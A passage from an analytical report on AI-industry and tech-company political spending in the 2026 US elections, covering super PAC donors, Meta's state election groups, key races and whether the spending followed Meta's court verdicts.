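|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | $25 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 |
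| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | $25 million |
| Total | | $75.1 million |

The filings attribute each Andreessen Horowitz gift equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) therefore lists each founder as a $25 million donor and leaves out the firm. Adding the firm's $50 million to the founders' combined $50 million would count the same money twice.

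These contributions account for only $50.1 million of the $125 million that the network said it raised in 2025. Some of the rest probably went to dark-money groups, and some may have been pledges. If Andreessen Horowitz's February gift had been entirely new money, the network's total should have reached $150 million by April, but it announced only "more than $140 million". NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the main donors, but neither appears in the super PAC's two reports.

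Most of the total predates the verdicts, even without counting the undocumented money. The contributions in the filings, plus Meta's $65 million and Anthropic's $20 million, come to about $160 million, or 84 percent of Issue One's figure.

The verdicts cannot have caused donations made before them. Alix Fraser presented the funding of super PACs as something the industry did "rather than changing course" after its defeats, although Issue One did not say outright that the money came after the verdicts. Issue One could have checked the dates, because Leading the Future filed its first report in January and its second on 15 April, six days before Issue One published.

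Expected court losses are also a poor explanation for most of this money. Leading the Future aimed to block burdensome AI regulation when it launched in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Meta is the exception among the large donors because it was already a defendant when it funded its own election groups.

There is little sign that donations surged after March either. Leading the Future's main super PAC had $51.1 million at the end of that month but only about $31 million in mid-July filings, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another gift as large as February's would probably have kept the balance from falling so far.

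### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. It supports candidates of both parties who share this aim and opposes those it believes would hold the industry back.

Leading the Future, the main super PAC, had bought no advertising of its own by early June 2026. It passes money to two affiliates, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It gave other political committees $10 million in 2025 and $10 million more in the first quarter of 2026. Think Big's filings list Leading the Future as a donor, so a viewer who wants to know who paid for a Think Big advertisement must also check Leading the Future's filings, which list Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The network also has a dark-money group, Build American AI, according to the newsletter Citation Needed.

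The affiliates' spending can be just as hard to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the Center's May complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which accuses American Mission and Think Big of paying for goods and services through shell companies to keep the real recipients out of their reports. The allegation comes from a group that opposes this kind of spending, and it concerns the affiliates' suppliers rather than their donors.

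OpenAI does not appear in the filings of Leading the Future's main super PAC through March 2026, although news reports often call Leading the Future an OpenAI group. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual.

### Public First and other groups that want safeguards

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter its influence. It too has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

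Anthropic's role is less direct than the phrase "Anthropic-backed" suggests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertising, but the money can still help the campaign indirectly if it pays for work that Public First would otherwise fund from other donations.

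Smaller groups on the same side included You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on AI regulation, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back.

By late June, groups that favoured stronger AI safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on candidates in the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups on Leading the Future's side, according to Transformer's figures in Fortune (2026). The difference weakens Issue One's description of the industry's operation as an effort to "kill safeguards", at least for super PACs.

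The two camps have some things in common. Anthropic's October draft bill would also have overridden some state laws. Like every other developer, Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Congress writes the rules.

### The cryptocurrency industry's example

Both networks borrowed tactics from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Sledge describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future also shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed.

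Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that $40.1 million of it went to the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. The industry also spent about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won.

A defeat like Brown's can affect politicians who never face an advertisement. If members of Congress believe that a hostile vote will bring $40 million into their next race, some may avoid the vote without Fairshake spending anything on them. This works only while the threat is believable, so Fairshake had good reason to take credit for Brown's defeat, whether or not its money caused it.

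AI donors were publicly copying this approach before any jury had decided against Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the plan on 13 February. Leading the Future was already spending on primaries, putting about $500,000 into the one for North Carolina's 1st Congressional District, and $500,000 and $750,000 into two in Texas. All three of its candidates came out ahead in early March.

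The advertisements seldom mentioned AI. One for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat in the House, praised her for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs", according to News Times (2026). An advertisement on a subject voters already care about is probably more effective than one about AI policy, and it avoids reminding them who paid. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future did promote AI in an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who lost. The advertisement warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit".

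### New York, South Carolina and other races

The table shows what the AI groups spent in five races. The figures come mainly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Leading the Future's network | Groups favouring safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
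| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado's 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

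A dash means that the sources report no spending.

#### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

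*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner did not oppose regulation. State legislators considering sponsoring an AI bill might still notice that Bores's work drew more than $8 million of advertising against him.

It is less clear whether that money decided the primary, since Bores might have lost to Lasher without it. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, almost half of which came from outside the two AI networks, and Public First's larger budget should have offset at least some of the attacks.

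#### South Carolina's Senate race

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive November race supported Darline Graham. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the same network, both backed her. Sataua puts the two groups' combined spending at $4.8 million, and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that late October filings showed $4.5 million, more than three times what pro-AI groups had spent on any other candidate.

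The Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, made the support a campaign issue, calling Graham "Data Center Darline". Andrews won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. Building the Future, which supports data centre construction, spent $2.51 million on the race, according to Transformer. It had reported no donations by 30 September, so the earliest voters could learn who funded it was shortly before the election.

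Democrats did well across the country that night, so Graham's defeat does not prove that voters punished her for siding with the industry. Ballot measures are better evidence of how voters felt about data centres, because people voted directly on the issue. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures.

#### North Carolina and Florida

Laurie Buckhout can count as both a success and a failure for Leading the Future. The group helped her win the Republican nomination in March, and Axios treated the result as part of a good night for the group. She then lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, by about three points. The Guardrails Alliance had spent $612,000 against her in that election, slightly more than Leading the Future spent to help her in the primary.

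In Florida, the Republican arm of Public First, which supports AI safeguards, spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future's Democratic arm, but Public First's candidate lost by five points in a good year for Democrats.

### The totals and what a win rate hides

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White, who counts $50.2 million of that as benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million as benefiting Republicans. White counts money spent in a primary as benefiting the party holding it, so the gap does not show that the industry preferred Democrats. The roughly $23 million spent for and against Bores probably accounts for almost all of it.

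The $79 million is also much less than the $190 million that Issue One counted in April, partly because the April figure included Meta's $65 million for state politics. Leading the Future also left much of its money unspent. Its network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, Sataua reports. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, according to Stan.

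Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. This caution seems inconsistent with an urgent attempt by the industry to overpower voters after losing in court. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on corporate political spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems that might take people's jobs.

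Cryptocurrency super PACs spent more than twice as much as the AI groups, $170.5 million on 100 seats. Fairshake said afterwards that its side had won 86 of the 93 races it entered, a success rate of 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were:

| Fairshake's races | Won | Entered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
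| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |

White counted 92 races rather than 93, but the overall rate is almost the same. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The largest loss was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Grigera Naón (2026) concluded in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the results had undermined what had looked like a reliable way to turn money into power.

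A win rate counts every race equally, regardless of how much the group spent or how certain the result was. Suppose a super PAC spends $150,000 supporting each of 26 candidates in safe seats, all of whom win, and $64 million on one close race, which it loses. Its win rate is 96 percent, although 94 percent of its money went to the race it lost. White found that cryptocurrency groups did spend about $150,000 on each of 26 seats.

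The same problem affects cryptocurrency and AI groups together. Races with almost certain winners made up 61 percent of the races they entered but received 18 percent of their money. The side they supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races whose results were known by the morning after the election. In those 12 races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, though the Ohio race accounts for most of the $74.7 million.

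A safe candidate who receives a group's money may be grateful or more willing to take its calls, and the group gets another victory to advertise. But the gift did not change who won, so it is not evidence that the group can defeat its opponents. Even a win in a close race is only weak evidence, because the candidate might have won without the help. Similarly, the losses of 2026 may reflect the Republicans' bad year more than the value of advertising.

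Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future lost its biggest bet, but Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races lost. Public First's better results included Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, and Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts survived a difficult challenge.

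### The Campaign Legal Center's study and the donors' defence

In a study dated 29 September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI donors to super PACs and dark-money groups. The $125 million that Leading the Future claimed for 2025 and Anthropic's first $20 million together equal about 80 percent of that total. If the counts cover the same groups, most of the money in the study also came before the verdicts.

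The study's account begins in late 2024, when AI companies and executives started giving to Donald Trump's inauguration. It argues that this spending brought them influence over the new administration, and that they then turned to Congress. The Center believes a few rich donors can dominate the debate over how the government regulates their products, while most Americans have no comparable way to be heard. It proposes stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the requirement that super PACs act independently of candidates.

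The Center's concern about access does not depend on whether the donors win elections. But its claim that corporations usually get the policies they pay for fits AI poorly so far, because Congress had not overridden state AI laws by October. The study also treats AI donors as one industry promoting its own interests, although the industry's largest networks spent about $23 million opposing each other over Bores.

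Leading the Future defends its spending as support for a policy it thinks would benefit the country. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that the group's candidates "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Donors have as much right as anyone to argue for such a framework. But when the group runs advertisements about drug companies and local jobs, it is not asking voters to support one, so a victory won with those advertisements is not a mandate for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a more practical objection in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

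## 2025 to November 2026: Meta's and Google's money in state politics

By early February 2026, seven weeks before the New Mexico verdict, Meta had put $65 million into groups that campaign in state elections. After the verdicts it took back $25 million. Google's spending on state elections is harder to trace, but Google and Meta supplied most of the money for a committee that spent $17 million on California's legislative races in 2026.

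Federal lobbying reports cover none of this money. It matters for Issue One's claim because it came from the companies that lost in court, unlike most of the money in federal races.

### Meta's four election groups

Meta put $20 million into its California group, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in July 2025. On 23 September, Meta launched a second group, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates of both parties. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), Brian Baker, a Republican operative, runs the second group with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm.

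Meta later added two groups, the Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, which summarises a New York Times report from February 2026. The groups began spending in Texas and Illinois.

| Group | Candidates it supports | Money from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Both parties, in several states | $45 million |
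| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California candidates | $20 million |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, including in Texas | $1.4 million in February 2026 |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, including in Illinois | – |

A dash means the sources give no figure. The first two amounts already add up to $65 million, so the money for the two smaller groups probably came out of the American Technology Excellence Project's share. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) was published on 2 February, so the whole sum was in place by then.

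### The companies' reasons and their critics' reply

Meta said it was spending to protect the AI industry. Quartz reports that Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president of public policy, blamed "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" for threatening American investment in AI. A company spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* that California's approach to regulation could block AI progress and endanger the state's lead in technology.

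Meta's complaint about a patchwork of inconsistent state laws is a better argument for a federal law than for spending on state elections. Friendlier legislators in Texas and California could make those states' laws fewer or weaker, but they would not make laws uniform across all 50 states. Either outcome would cut Meta's costs, but only uniform laws would resolve the inconsistency.

Supporters of state laws reply that states can respond faster than a deadlocked Congress and fit rules to local needs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, argues that technology companies have to spend so much because people do not like them and they are "on the wrong side of history". TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, about 1 percent of what Meta put into its California group.

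Meta's public statements about the groups focused on AI, but its aims in the states are wider. Meta writes on its political engagement page that the groups will support candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", which include young people's safety and preserving Section 230. Issue One therefore had some reason to connect the election money to the subjects of the two trials, even though Meta had committed it beforehand.

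Meta wants child-safety laws that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. That would put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores. Meta and Google were co-defendants in Los Angeles and pay for some of the same election campaigns, but their interests conflict on this proposal.

### Texas and Illinois

Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans before the Texas primary in early March. The largest share, about $495,000, supported Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, according to Waltens of the conservative news site Texas Scorecard. The comptroller collects the state's taxes and administers its tax exemption for data centres, which may explain Meta's interest in the office. The group spent between $152,000 and $194,000 supporting each of three state Senate candidates, Trent Ashby,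 David Cook and Brett Ligon. Most of the rest supported state House members seeking re-election, in amounts below $40,000.

Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, where state and local officials disagree about whether to regulate such sites because of their water use. The Texas Tribune reports that the leaders of both legislative chambers have made the subject a priority for the 2027 session. This gives Meta a reason, unrelated to either verdict, to care who sits in the next legislature.

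In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four Democratic primaries for the state legislature, and one of the candidates it backed won. According to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and the incumbent Jamie Andrade lost.

A super PAC funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel backed the same three losing candidates as Meta, but its candidates won the other seven races it entered. Meta's poor record may therefore reflect its choice of candidates more than any hostility to technology money. Four races are also too few to show much about the effect of the money.

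Illinois voted on 17 March, a week before the New Mexico verdict. Meta's election groups were already campaigning in two states, for candidates of both parties, when the company lost its first case.

### AI and child-safety bills in California

The two companies had most at stake in California. Democrats have a supermajority in its legislature, and lawmakers had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since the session began in December 2024, according to Route Fifty (2026). Half a dozen other bills dealt with data centres.

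One of the best-known earlier fights was over Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test large AI models for potential harm to society. Google publicly opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, told Koseff (2024) that Google's lobbying in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that its opposition took place much more online. Lobbying totals would therefore have understated Google's campaign against the bill.

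In October 2025, Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which sets safety rules for companion chatbots, but vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, a stricter bill to keep children off chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He also signed Assembly Bill 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age range to apps. That law gave Meta part of what it wanted from the app stores, but not a requirement for parental approval.

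These decisions came at least five months before the verdicts and gave the companies a reason to care who became the next governor. In 2026, Meta lobbied against the bill with fines of up to $1 million per child, which was the state proposal closest to the Los Angeles case.

### Lobbying in Sacramento

Technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state's government. That figure includes spending on both lobbying and political campaigns. Meta spent a record amount lobbying state officials that year, and Google spent more than $3.5 million lobbying on technology issues.

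These totals show that Meta was already setting lobbying records in Sacramento before the verdicts. They provide a baseline, but cannot show whether either company lobbied more there afterwards.

The timing of lobbying can be misleading. Google spent $120,000 on lobbying California's government in the third quarter of 2023 and $10.7 million in the same quarter of 2024, about 89 times as much. Google also lost the federal antitrust case over internet search in August 2024, so the dates alone might lead a reader to conclude that it was lobbying because of the loss.

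But CalMatters traces the increase to a bill that would have made large platforms pay news publishers an annual fee for linking to their stories. The bill directly threatened Google's income, while California's legislature could do little about the antitrust case because it was federal.

### California's 2026 elections

Companies can give much more through outside groups than to candidates. An individual may give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but there is no limit on independent spending for advertisements and mail. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on legislative races by 29 October 2026, compared with nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022. Spending rose by about $25 million from 2022 to 2024, when there was no verdict to explain the increase, and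 by only slightly more from 2024 to 2026.

Johnson and Kimelman found that technology companies and investors supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to these groups. After the election, Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, put Silicon Valley's total spending on the races at $50 million or more. Much of this did not come from the companies that lost in March:

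| Committee | Main donors | Spending on legislative races |
|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, an investor | $24 million |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million |

Even if Meta and Google had paid for all of California Leads' spending, that would be only about a third of the $50 million. Meta's own California group also spent money, including about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

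CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) reports that the groups concentrated on competitive districts with a Democrat and a Republican on the ballot, and on safe Democratic districts where a moderate faced a progressive. Two candidates from the same party can meet in November because California's primary advances the two with the most votes, whatever their party.

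Outside money can change which Democrat wins a safe Democratic seat, though it has little effect on which party wins. That makes such spending a better investment than the cryptocurrency industry's donations to candidates who were almost certain to win anyway.

#### The 67th Assembly District

In the race for the 67th Assembly District, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, for example, the labour leader Ada Briceño had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her campaign's polling showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city councillor.

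Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Meta, Google, Airbnb and Larsen. Almost 1,560 individual donors would have to give the legal maximum to match that sum. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000, while two card rooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 on Briceño's side.

Briceño missed the November ballot, and Pulido won the seat. She told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". Her explanation is plausible, because her opponents' spending advantage was so large and few voters would have known either candidate well. But she has an obvious reason to blame the money, and a campaign's own polls are not neutral evidence.

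#### Other results

Pulido was one of at least nine Democrats with business support who won seats. Another was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councillor backed by a Meta-funded committee, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026).

Two days after the June primary, *Tech Bet Big on California* (Smith, 2026) described it as a terrible night for the companies, although officials were still counting ballots in some of the best-known races. By November, almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology-funded groups had won.

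One exception was Jackie Elward, a union-backed progressive in the 12th Assembly District, north of San Francisco. Two Silicon Valley billionaires funded a super PAC that spent nearly $4 million to support her Democratic opponent. Elward made the money an issue in her campaign and won, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). Her victory shows that this kind of spending can provoke a reaction, but it is not evidence about Meta or Google, which did not fund the super PAC.

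As in the federal races, most of the advertisements did not discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The nine winners' votes on AI and child-safety bills will be better evidence of what Meta and Google gained than the number of seats their candidates won.

### Payments before and after the verdicts

The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million to Meta in July and August, and the California group refunded $3 million in August. Together, the refunds came to 38 percent of what Meta had given. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarises the New York Times report that revealed them. The refunds suggest that Meta's court losses in March did not lead it to spend more on state elections.

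Meta's spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and would not explain them. Meta is unlikely to have needed the savings, because $25 million is about 0.2 percent of the minimum it agreed to pay the states that summer. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. AI donors may have had a common reason to hold back, such as the unpopularity of their money, but two decisions are weak evidence for that.

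The refunds also came while Meta's legal position was getting worse. In August it lost the public nuisance case in New Mexico and settled with most of the states. If Meta had been using state elections to limit the damage from its lawsuits, it would have had little reason to withdraw money that month.

The dates of the advertisements fit Issue One's explanation better than the dates of Meta's donations. The campaign against Briceño began 16 days after the New Mexico verdict, and both defendant companies helped fund it. But California's primary was in June, and groups usually advertise in the weeks before people vote. Meta's groups had done the same in Texas and Illinois before either jury reached a verdict. Airbnb and Larsen, who were not involved in the trials, also helped pay for the campaign against Briceño.

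The advertising dates do not show when Meta and Google gave California Leads its money. Even if Meta supplied all of the committee's $17 million after March, it gave $8 million less than Meta received in refunds. Google has no known refund to offset its donations. If Google gave most of its share in April or later, its state election spending rose after the verdict, but the pending AI and data centre bills would explain the increase at least as well as its $1.8 million share of K.G.M.'s award.
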